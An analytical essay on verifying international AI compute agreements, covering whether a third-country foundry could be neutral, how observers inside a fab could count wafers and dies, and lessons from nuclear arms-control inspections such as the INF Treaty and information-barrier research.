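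Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union built their own missiles, declared them, and let each other inspect them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems. They also caught the few serious violations states are known to have attempted.

Inspections can deter fraud even if they often miss it. Suppose the state gains G from a successful fraud and loses L if it is exposed. If the chance of detection is p, the state gains on average from fraud only when (1 − p)G > pL. If L is nine times G, a 10% chance of detection removes the expected gain. The state also has to decide on an altered circuit before it makes the masks, months before it knows which chips inspectors will choose. Inspectors could keep some samples under seal and re-examine them when microscopes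 improve. And the state would have to trust its own designers and engineers to stay silent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective checks on claims about chip production.

But deterrence depends on evidence that other governments will believe, and a weak random number generator can pass for a design mistake. The state might then have to replace the chips without facing the full penalty. Replacement could cost enough to make governments hesitate. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

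The missile precedent is also weaker than it looks, because inspectors could count and measure missiles with their own instruments, while an attestation comes from the chip whose trustworthiness is in doubt. The nuclear record includes a closer parallel to the 12,000 hidden chips. International inspections that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspections were under way.

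At the average performance implied by Epoch AI's figures, 12,000 hidden Ascend chips would equal about 7,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so the secret site could break the kind of rule they want to verify. That risk might be acceptable under an agreement with a much higher threshold. For stricter limits, the inspecting side would need reliable evidence of how many working chips the foundry produced, which neither enrollment nor samples can provide.

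## Would a foundry in a third country be neutral?

Unlike a domestic foundry, a foreign one could give the inspecting side a count of working chips that comes from a company outside the inspected state's control. The finished accelerators would also have to cross a border, where customs officers keep their own records. In the batch of 100,000 chips above, the state hid 12,000 by telling its foundry to record them as scrap. With a foreign foundry, it would have to bribe, pressure or deceive people under another government, any of whom could report it.

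Using a foundry in a third country helps only if the inspected state stops making accelerators at home or lets inspectors watch the plants that make them. China could buy its declared chips abroad and make undeclared ones at SMIC, and American companies could do the same in Arizona.

Even an honest foundry may not know whom it is supplying. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank paper on export controls, reports the allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei at the time. The affair became public in 2024, after the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made.

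### Who can put pressure on the foundry?

A plant's location determines which country's police can enter it and which country's courts can give it orders. Other governments may influence it through the designer, the certificate authority or the companies that supply its equipment.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers of leading chips, according to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. ASML would have little opportunity to plant a Trojan, because its machines print whatever is on the mask. But the machines need regular servicing, so a government that can stop ASML's engineers from visiting a foundry can put heavy pressure on it.

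The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would use this kind of pressure against China's chip industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) states that the United States and its allies have an advantage in chip-making equipment. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that partner governments would get 150 days to align their export controls, and that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The managers of a foundry in a third country would know that Washington could put the same kind of pressure on them, even though the bill does not target their foundry.

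Some suppliers could compromise the chips themselves, as well as apply pressure. Design software can alter a circuit, and two of its largest suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Test machines may handle the chips' keys, and the leading makers are Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States.

### The foundries that could do the work

Very few companies can make a leading accelerator. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90%. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

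| Foundry | Position in 2026 | Ties to the United States | Ties to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Makes most leading accelerators | Largest customers; plants in Arizona | Beijing claims Taiwan; plant in Nanjing |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Advanced processes but far fewer customers; also makes HBM | Home country is a treaty ally; plant in Texas | Large memory plant in Xi'an |
| Intel's plant in Ireland | Mainly makes Intel's own processors | American company, partly owned by the US government | China is a major market |
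| Rapidus (Japan) | Plans volume production in 2027 | Home country is a treaty ally; process based on IBM research | Few |

TSMC has a strong commercial reason to stay honest, because customers who compete with each other all give it their designs, and it could lose many of them after one proven case of tampering. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, and in 2025 its government added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list. China regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would be unlikely to sign an agreement that called it a third country, so the text might have to name the company instead. American inspectors would worry that China could put Taiwan under military pressure while the agreement was in force.

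Using Samsung would avoid the dispute over Taiwan, and the United States and China both have some leverage over the company. The United States stations troops in South Korea, and Samsung's plant in Xi'an, which makes a large part of its flash memory, depends on both China's goodwill and American permission to import equipment. This might make Samsung reluctant to offend either side, but either side could also ask it for a favour. A plant's location may reveal little about which governments have influence over its owner. Intel has a plant in Ireland, for example, but the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025.

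Export rules now prevent these companies from serving both sides equally. American rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and since 2020 they have stopped TSMC from making Huawei's processors. Under a January 2025 rule, foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted accelerator unless, for example, an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

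NVIDIA, by contrast, already has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Third-country production is therefore normal for American designers, while a leading Chinese designer would need a US licence for it. China can buy some foreign-made accelerators, at least on paper. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the US government has reviewed applications to export NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips case by case. But American companies design these chips and would still control the firmware and certificates.

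### Crypto AG

The best-known case of false neutrality in security equipment is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. Swiss neutrality was part of its appeal. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the owners. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story in 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

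The machines encrypted a message by combining it with a stream of apparently random symbols. American and German cryptologists designed streams that only they could predict. They wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them. The altered random number generator that Becker and colleagues built decades later had much the same properties.

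Most of the staff knew nothing about it. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after he fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines and the Americans could no longer read Syrian messages. Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, though nobody had ever told him who owned the company. His suspicions led to a Swiss police inquiry that found no proof. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines, but Crypto AG denied it and stayed in business.

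The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018. Switzerland did not protect the customers either. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the weak machines since 1993 and later used the weaknesses itself.

Inspectors who interviewed the company's staff would have heard mostly sincere denials, and the host government had its own reason to keep quiet. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected it had ties to the West. A rival in an AI agreement would probably be just as suspicious.

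Crypto AG designed its machines as well as building them, and its customers had to accept its secret algorithms. A foundry, by contrast, builds from someone else's layout, which both states could hold and compare with samples. TSMC and Samsung are also large listed companies, so a secret owner is hard to imagine. Secret cooperation by a few employees is much more plausible, and it might be enough to change a chip's doping.

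### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weaker accelerator that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export limits. TSMC made its processor in Taiwan. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and claims from American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be remotely disabled. It told NVIDIA to explain itself and submit documents.

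The regulator's public notice contained no technical evidence, such as an altered circuit, a sample of dishonest firmware or a recording of suspicious network traffic. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a longer published reply that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. He distinguished such a switch from optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe function. This was a sensible argument against building a backdoor, but it gave China no way to check that NVIDIA had not built one.

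In August 2025, news agencies reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that NVIDIA had told suppliers to stop work on it. The regulator had not yet published any proof. China may have been sincerely worried, but it also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. The summons came only weeks after the US government lifted a ban on H20 sales, and Chinese officials had reason to resist a new dependence on NVIDIA.

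The regulator did not accuse TSMC of anything. Its suspicion fell on the designer, so a more neutral foundry would not have helped.

NVIDIA has since moved closer to the tracking that worried Beijing. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster that chip tracking was feasible. The software is unlikely to ease Beijing's suspicions, even though tracking software that the customer knows about is not a backdoor.

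### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In July the bill was set to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a bill restricting chip sales to China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, backed all three on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed.

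The final wording was not yet public. The fullest recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre accelerators exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be an on-site audit, a location check that times the chip's replies to a trusted server, or a periodic statement from a company that all its chips are accounted for.

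Some parts of the amendment would help a foundry that wants to look neutral. Its requirements would not apply to a company that only fabricates chips for others. The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. TSMC could truthfully tell a Chinese inspector that the Act did not order it to change any chip's hardware.

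Other parts would make neutrality harder to claim:

- The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require anyone involved in its manufacture to supply information for it. A foundry could therefore have to help maintain an American registry.
- The periodic statements would come from American companies, their subsidiaries or others that the Secretary considers reliable.
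- Chips inside the United States would be exempt.
- The Secretary could require stronger mechanisms after a later assessment. The clause on kill switches says only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require one, which is weaker than a ban.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the record is optional and argues that it should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. The record could help American inspectors, but it would help Chinese inspectors much less because the US government keeps it and it leaves out chips in the United States. An agreement would therefore need a registry that both states could check.

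CSIS warns that an earlier version of the bill could lead buyers to suppliers in countries that seem more neutral, such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. A designer in one of those countries could control its own firmware and certificates, which would be a real gain. But none of the four has a foundry that makes leading accelerators for other companies, so the designer would probably still depend on TSMC. Beijing objected to all three measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

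### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. The Lithuanian government's published version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits the signatories to mutual prosperity and economic security and calls a reliable supply chain indispensable. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also mentions President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy.

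Neither passage gives Washington any power over a foundry, but the group's purpose is less neutral. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition to compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default."

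By June 2026 Pax Silica's members included South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the home countries of Samsung, Rapidus and ASML, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan was not on the newspaper's list, though its security ties to Washington are closer than those of many members. In November ten governments, including South Korea and Japan but not the Netherlands, signed a further declaration and proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration addresses economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China.

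A Chinese inspector would want some reason to believe that South Korea would refuse to let American agents alter a chip. South Korea's membership, which involves a promise to cooperate with the United States on the security of chip supply chains, hardly provides one, though it does not show that South Korea would let them.

### Dividing the work among countries

If no country is neutral, the two states could divide the work among several countries. One could fabricate the chips, a second could package and test them, and a third could enroll them. Each would then have a record that the others could check.

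Suppose the foundry reports 70,000 good dies, the packaging house reports 66,000 finished accelerators and 4,000 failures, and the certificate authority enrolls 66,000 chips. If the packaging house kept 2,000 working accelerators and reported them as failures, it will have only 2,000 actual failures to hand over when inspectors ask for the scrap. If the foundry hides 5,000 good dies, someone else has to package them and, at six stacks of high-bandwidth memory per accelerator, get 30,000 stacks from one of the few companies that make them.

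Dividing the work among three companies protects well against false totals, but much less well against tampering with keys and circuits, which a single company can do alone. The foundry can still weaken the random number generator without help, and the test house can still copy injected keys. Splitting the work can even raise the risk of this kind of fraud. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of secretly working for the inspected state, independently of the others. The chance that all three would join a fraud that needs them all is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if a single company did everything.

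The companies are unlikely to be independent in practice. A Taiwanese foundry, a South Korean memory maker and a Japanese test house have different governments, but all three governments rely on the United States for security. Malaysia, already a major centre for packaging and testing, might be more acceptable to China, but CSIS lists it among the main hubs for diverting chips. The certificate authority needs only secure offices and equipment, so the states have far more choice about where to put it.

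**Letting each side choose a plant** for its own accelerators is little better for the inspecting side than domestic production. If the inspecting side chooses the plant instead, it can trust the keys, but the inspected state has to run its most valuable models on chips from its rival's preferred supplier.

The states could instead have two plants make the same design, then compare the chips to look for tampering. This is difficult because foundries use different cells and design rules. Elon Musk said in 2025 that Samsung and TSMC would make slightly different versions of Tesla's AI5 chip for this reason. Examiners would have to compare each version with its own layout and could not use one version as a reference for the other.

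A more promising option is to put two small security dies in each accelerator's package, one from each side's chosen plant. The registry would accept a reply only if both dies had signed it. The inspected state would need both keys to impersonate the accelerator, and a plant that favoured it could supply only one. The inspecting side would also need both keys to forge a report. Each state would want to limit what its rival's die could read, since that die would sit inside a machine that handles secret work.

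| Fraud | One foreign company does everything | Fabrication, packaging and enrollment divided | Two security dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied keys | That company | Test house, if it injects the keys | Both plants |
| Weakened generator or substituted PUF | That company | Foundry | Both plants |
| False certificates | That company | Authority, if false entries replace real chips; otherwise authority and packaging house | Both sides' authorities |
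| Chips never enrolled | That company | Foundry and a second packaging house; or the first one, if nobody checks its scrap | Processor's foundry and a packaging house |
| Misused firmware signature | Designer | Designer | Designer |

The table shows who would have to take part in each fraud. Two security dies give the best protection for keys, but they still depend on the main processor for a measurement of the software it is running. A dishonest designer could give both dies the same false measurement, and both would sign it. The inspected state could also move the dies to another machine, unless removing them from the package was difficult or left visible damage.

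## What could observers inside a fab establish?

Even if several companies divide the work, each side still relies on records that someone else wrote. Under joint observation, inspectors from both sides would use their own instruments inside the plant and keep their own records. The plant could be in the inspected state or a third country. Their presence would help most in establishing how many working chips the plant made, which inspectors cannot determine from enrollment and laboratory samples.

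### Following a wafer through the plant

Observers could start when the designer's layout file arrives, by calculating its hash and checking that it matches the reference design's. The foundry then adds filler shapes and distorts the lines so that they come out correctly on silicon, so the file used to make the masks has a different hash. To connect the two files, observers would have to repeat the conversion using correction recipes that foundries guard closely. They would also be handling the designer's complete layout.

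A leading chip needs dozens of masks. Observers could seal them in numbered boxes and log every time the foundry takes one out. They could then confirm that the foundry used the same set for the whole run, though not that the masks were right to begin with. This makes laboratory samples far more informative, because a foundry that could switch masks unseen might alter only a few of the chips, which a sample could miss.

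Blank wafers enter the production line in pods of 25, each wafer with its own engraved number. Observers could scan the numbers and compare them with deliveries from the wafer suppliers. They should also scan the test wafers that a fab uses to adjust its machines, because otherwise the foundry could disguise product wafers as test wafers. Observers at this point in the line would learn how much the foundry makes and for whom.

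If production takes three months, a plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 30,000 inside at any time, many of them waiting in storage. Cameras could watch the storage area, and observers could remove wafers at random. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests examining some chips midway through production. This could save the laboratory a lot of work, because the transistors are exposed until the foundry adds the wiring. But a half-finished wafer reveals how the foundry builds its transistors, and the movement records reveal the order and length of its production steps.

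At the first electrical test, observers could copy the result for every position on every wafer and repeat some of the tests on their own machine. They would learn the yield, which foundries rarely disclose. Their machine could also read out a chip's key if it already had one, so it would be safer for the chip to generate its key after this test.

Failed dies need as much attention as good ones, because a die with too many faults to sell can still compute and might be useful at a secret site. The H100's processor, for example, has 144 computing units, and NVIDIA sells it with at most 132 switched on. Observers could count and seal the failed dies, retest a sample and watch the rest being destroyed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would sensibly treat broken and surplus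 chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

Packaging often takes place in another building or another country, so the dies would have to travel in sealed containers. Observers at the packaging site could count the dies and memory stacks going in and the accelerators coming out. They would also learn who the suppliers are, how the packaging process works and how many accelerators each customer receives.

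At enrollment, observers could confirm that the socket holds a real accelerator and add their side's secret value to its key. They would see few trade secrets, since the main output is a list of public keys. Speed would be the main difficulty. A plant that finishes 420,000 accelerators a month has to enroll one about every six seconds, day and night. At that rate, machines that both sides had checked would have to do the routine work.

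### Making the numbers add up

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 63 dies the size of the H100's processor. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month therefore starts 630,000 dies, and observers need to know what happened to each one. With plausible but invented yields, the account for one month's wafers might look like this:

| What happened to the dies | Number |
|---|---|
| Lost on 200 wafers that the plant scrapped whole | 12,600 |
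| Failed the first electrical test | 187,400 |
| Failed during packaging or final test | 10,000 |
| Went to a laboratory as samples | 420 |
| Enrolled | 419,580 |
| **Total** | **630,000** |

Observers would have to follow the same wafers from start to finish. If they compared the wafers started in March with the chips finished in March, they would be comparing different batches, and changes in the stock of unfinished wafers could hide a loss.

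A 1% gap would mean 6,300 missing dies. If that happened every month, the annual total would be 75,600, enough for 75,600 accelerators with one processor die each.

Each registry entry would list the chip's batch, wafer and position on the wafer, so that observers could match the count to the registry by comparing entries with their copies of the test results. Anyone registering a key made on a laptop would have to give it a position, but every position would already belong to an enrolled chip, a laboratory sample or a piece of scrap. An accelerator with two processor dies would have one entry listing both positions.

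A careful foundry could avoid leaving a gap in its records by listing 6,300 working dies as failures. This would lower the yield at the first test from 69.6% to 68.6%. Ordinary production changes can easily move the yield by more than that, so observers could not prove false reporting from the yield alone.

Retesting the scrap is the better check. If the false failures were still in it, about 3.3% of the dies recorded as failing the first test would work. Observers who retested 100 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. A single working die could be an honest testing error, but several would need explaining. The foundry should have to submit its results before it learns which dies the observers will retest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar arrangement at nuclear plants, where, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons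 for AI Treaties*, operators declare certain deliveries and hold the material for a set time in case inspectors arrive at short notice.

The foundry could avoid the scrap check by leaving 100 wafers out of the records from the beginning. Those wafers would fill only four pods out of 400, and all the later totals would still agree. The most important count is therefore of the wafers entering the line.

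Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the most that a plant could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Such an estimate could expose a large lie about capacity, but it is too rough to detect a discrepancy of 100 wafers. Suppose a lithography machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and each product wafer needs 20 exposures. The machine could handle 5,400 product wafers in a 30-day month if it ran without a break. If inspectors misjudged its idle time by 10% of the month, their estimate would be wrong by 540 wafers, or about 34,000 dies.

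*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes closer checks. Inspectors could install instruments on the machines or their power supplies, monitor the plant's purchases and watch its exits. To find undeclared machines, they could compare the building with its floor plans and look for hidden rooms. These measures overlap, so the foundry would have to defeat several of them to hide the same 100 wafers.

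### What the foundry would have to reveal

A meaningful count would inevitably reveal some secrets. If observers know that 630,000 dies became 420,000 working accelerators, they can calculate that the overall yield was two thirds. A competitor could use that figure to estimate the foundry's costs. If the plant belonged to SMIC, American officials could use the yield to judge how well their export controls were working, which might make China reluctant to accept an inspection.

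Other secrets are easier to protect. Under some nuclear treaties, the host escorts the inspectors, controls where they go, provides some of their equipment and examines the rest. The inspectors can test the equipment against calibration standards in case the host has tampered with it. This works well for scales and radiation detectors, but a chip tester is a complicated computer that could pass a calibration check while hiding a malicious function. Each side would probably want to bring its own tester and let the other side take apart an identical one.

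A fab that makes accelerators may also make phone chips for companies outside the agreement. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that plants making key security components would have to keep that work separate from other production. Separation would protect other customers' secrets and give observers fewer wafers to follow, but it would be hard to arrange at a plant that sends all its wafers through the same expensive machines. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, and builders of new fabs could follow similar advice.

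### Why watching the machines is not enough

An observer beside a lithography machine can count the wafers going in and coming out, but cannot see the circuit patterns printed on them. The smallest features are tens of nanometres wide, too small for an ordinary camera to photograph because visible light has wavelengths of 400 to 700 nanometres. The machine also moves the same way whether the mask carries the agreed design or an altered one.

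The plant's records are little help. They may show that a wafer received the right number of exposures from masks with the right ID numbers, but an altered mask can carry the same ID as the original. Fabs have inspection machines with much better resolution, but these often find defects by comparing neighbouring dies. An altered mask would give all the neighbours the same alteration, so the comparison would not reveal it. Becker and colleagues' doping attack would be especially hard to notice, because the foundry could carry it out with its usual machines and the usual number of steps.

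*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that manufacturing equipment could be locked so that it cannot make a different design until a representative of an international body approves it. The lock would need some way to recognise a design. If it read a label, a foundry could put the approved label on an altered mask. Examining the pattern itself would require a trusted copy of the converted layout and an instrument that both sides trust. A lock would still make an unauthorised production run harder to arrange, especially if only a few employees knew about the run.

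To learn what circuit the plant printed, observers would still have to choose masks or chips and send them to a laboratory for imaging.

### The watch on Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each country keep inspectors permanently at a missile plant in the other. American inspectors went to Votkinsk in Russia, where the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

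Each side could station 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They lived nearby and kept watch around the clock but never went inside. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a fence with sensors or cameras and a few approved exits for anything large enough to hold a banned missile. The host had to give notice before such an object left, and the inspectors then looked at it, measured or weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. The rules also banned open underground passages and required notice of incoming helicopters and cranes.

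The INF Treaty allowed resident inspectors at missile plants for thirteen years, as Scher and colleagues note. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under the later START I treaty. The arrangement survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and several changes of government on both sides, which is encouraging for proposals to put permanent observers in a fab.

But a missile is much easier to stop at a gate than a chip, because the inspectors could ignore anything too small to contain one. Guards at a fab would have to search bags and parcels, since 6,300 bare dies the size of the H100's would weigh about nine kilograms and take up roughly four litres. A gate at the packaging plant would be more useful because finished accelerators are bulkier. Observers at a fab would also need to go inside to count wafers and scrap, whereas the INF inspectors had no right to enter the plant.

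The missile inspectors also had a simpler task, because they could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its size and shape, without knowing how either worked. Two accelerators can have the same size, weight and speed even though the foundry can calculate the key of only one. Scher and colleagues accept that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it does, and they leave the monitoring methods to an annex that hasn't been written. They expect inspectors to recognise AI chips easily by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could use those features to tell an accelerator from a phone processor, but not to check whether the accelerator had been altered.

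### How ready is fab inspection?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the most optimistic rating of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs. It rates their feasibility as "High", meaning that there are no major technological hurdles, and puts the preparation time at less than a year. The rating assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the paper describes its ratings as quick estimates, most made with low confidence.

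The rating seems fair for counting chips. Inspectors already know how to use cameras, seals and inventories, and Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If each side kept one person around the clock at each of the seven points described above, a plant would need about 60 observers working 40-hour weeks. That is twice the number either side could keep at a missile plant under the INF Treaty, but it is not impossible. Persuading foundries to reveal their yields could take longer than training the observers.

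Under the draft treaty, plants that refused to be monitored would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's administrators were satisfied with the monitoring. Monitoring would run from fabrication, including that of high-bandwidth memory, until the chips were installed in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the supply chain is so narrow, although they acknowledge that China has an emerging one of its own.

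But the "High" rating also covers checking that a fab is building the agreed security features into its chips, which is much harder. The same paper lists secure chip identities separately, with a preparation time of one to three years, and rates secure cryptographic functions on the chip only "Medium". In both cases it is unclear how well existing chips would resist a determined attacker, so new chips might be necessary. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly lists inspections to limit production or enforce the use of authorised designs separately from verification of the chips' governance mechanisms.

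Aarne and Petrie have the most detailed plan for the harder task. They want to protect a "guarantee processor", a separate security chip that would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and report on its work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same project, says that people who distrust the chip's designers or manufacturers should be able to audit it. Aarne and Petrie would protect its production in several ways:

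- Security cameras and on-site staff, perhaps one person from each major bloc at all times, would watch every facility involved.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and a random draw would decide which test facility received it.
- Laboratories would test about one finished device in every thousand, with detailed imaging for some of them.
- Customers would receive randomly chosen devices, so that a state could not arrange to buy a compromised batch.
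- Outside teams, including intelligence agencies, would try to defeat the whole system and earn rewards if they succeeded.

They calculate that sampling one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of including at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. They also argue that an attacker would have to get past the observers, corrupt the random draw, control a test facility and then escape the final sample. They think a basic version of the wider system, which includes a registry and agreed designs, could be scaled up relatively quickly, but very high assurance would take longer.

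This reasoning is strong against someone who wants to slip a few altered chips into a large production run, but weaker against a state that alters the masks before production begins. If every chip has the same weakness, the state doesn't need to corrupt the draw or steer a batch to a particular customer, as long as the tests and the microscope will miss the weakness, as they would a doping change. Random delivery would also do little good if the plant supplied only the inspected state.

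Observers at the enrollment station could record everything that passes between the chip and the factory's equipment. If the chip sends out a public key and receives no private key, they have good evidence that the factory did not inject one at that station. Like the other safeguards at enrollment, the recording would not rule out a weakened generator, so their confidence in the key would still depend on the laboratory.

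Observers also can't supervise past production. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an early verification system would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because its chips would have been made without international scrutiny. They would use it temporarily if there were nothing better, and take apart samples of the existing components to compare them with the manufacturer's design documents. For accelerators already in data centres, inspectors would have no sealed masks to show which chips a sample represents, and no independent count of how many the factory made.

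## Could an agreement work without a foundry that both sides trust?

If the two states cannot agree on a foundry, they could look for checks that work even when some chips are compromised. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Researchers have therefore tried to build an information barrier, a sealed system that analyses the radiation and shows only pass or fail.

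Both sides have to trust this equipment. The inspected state, or host, needs to know that the equipment won't leak the measurement, and the inspectors need to know that the result is genuine. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication.

Authentication must rule out a "hidden switch", which makes the equipment work correctly in tests but give altered results in use. Tolk warns that performance tests cannot find one. Instead, inspectors should buy parts anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter, and send randomly chosen units to a trusted laboratory. They must take these samples before the equipment measures anything sensitive, because afterwards it may contain secrets. For the same reason, a state might refuse to hand over an accelerator that has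 run its best models. Nobody could buy 100,000 accelerators anonymously, though inspectors might buy the parts for a small monitoring device that way.

### Two attempts at a shared machine

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to verify material from dismantled weapons (IAEA, 2001). *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the system that the three parties' experts specified. It would check whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass was above an agreed threshold. Its computers would have no hard drives and would lose all secret data when the power went off.

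The system would have an open mode, in which inspectors could see the raw data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode, in which they would get only yes or no answers. The measuring equipment would receive no signal showing which mode was on, so a cheat could not simply program it to measure accurately only in open mode. But something else, such as the radiation itself, could still trigger a hidden switch.

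American experts built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Intermittent faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and the builders took a long time to trace them because secure mode also hid the diagnostic information. By 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the initiative, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP. The technical work continued, and scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF had built it under contract with Los Alamos, according to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*.

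If the host builds the machine, certification is easier but authentication is harder. As a researcher points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine always show a green light.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, tried joint design instead. Hoibraten (2011) reports that the two countries agreed on a design and each built a prototype. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. The electronics used ordinary commercial components, so agreeing on the design did not establish that every part did only what it was supposed to do.

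In a 2010 exercise, British staff played the host and Norwegians played the inspectors. The host insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment but let the inspectors choose seals at random. According to the UK–Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), random selection only partly made up for the inspectors' lack of control, and they ended with low confidence in their results. The host also refused to explain how the weapon container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work.

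### Processors from before anyone had a motive

Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that about thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both sides. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics and proposed using the MOS 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s for early home computers.

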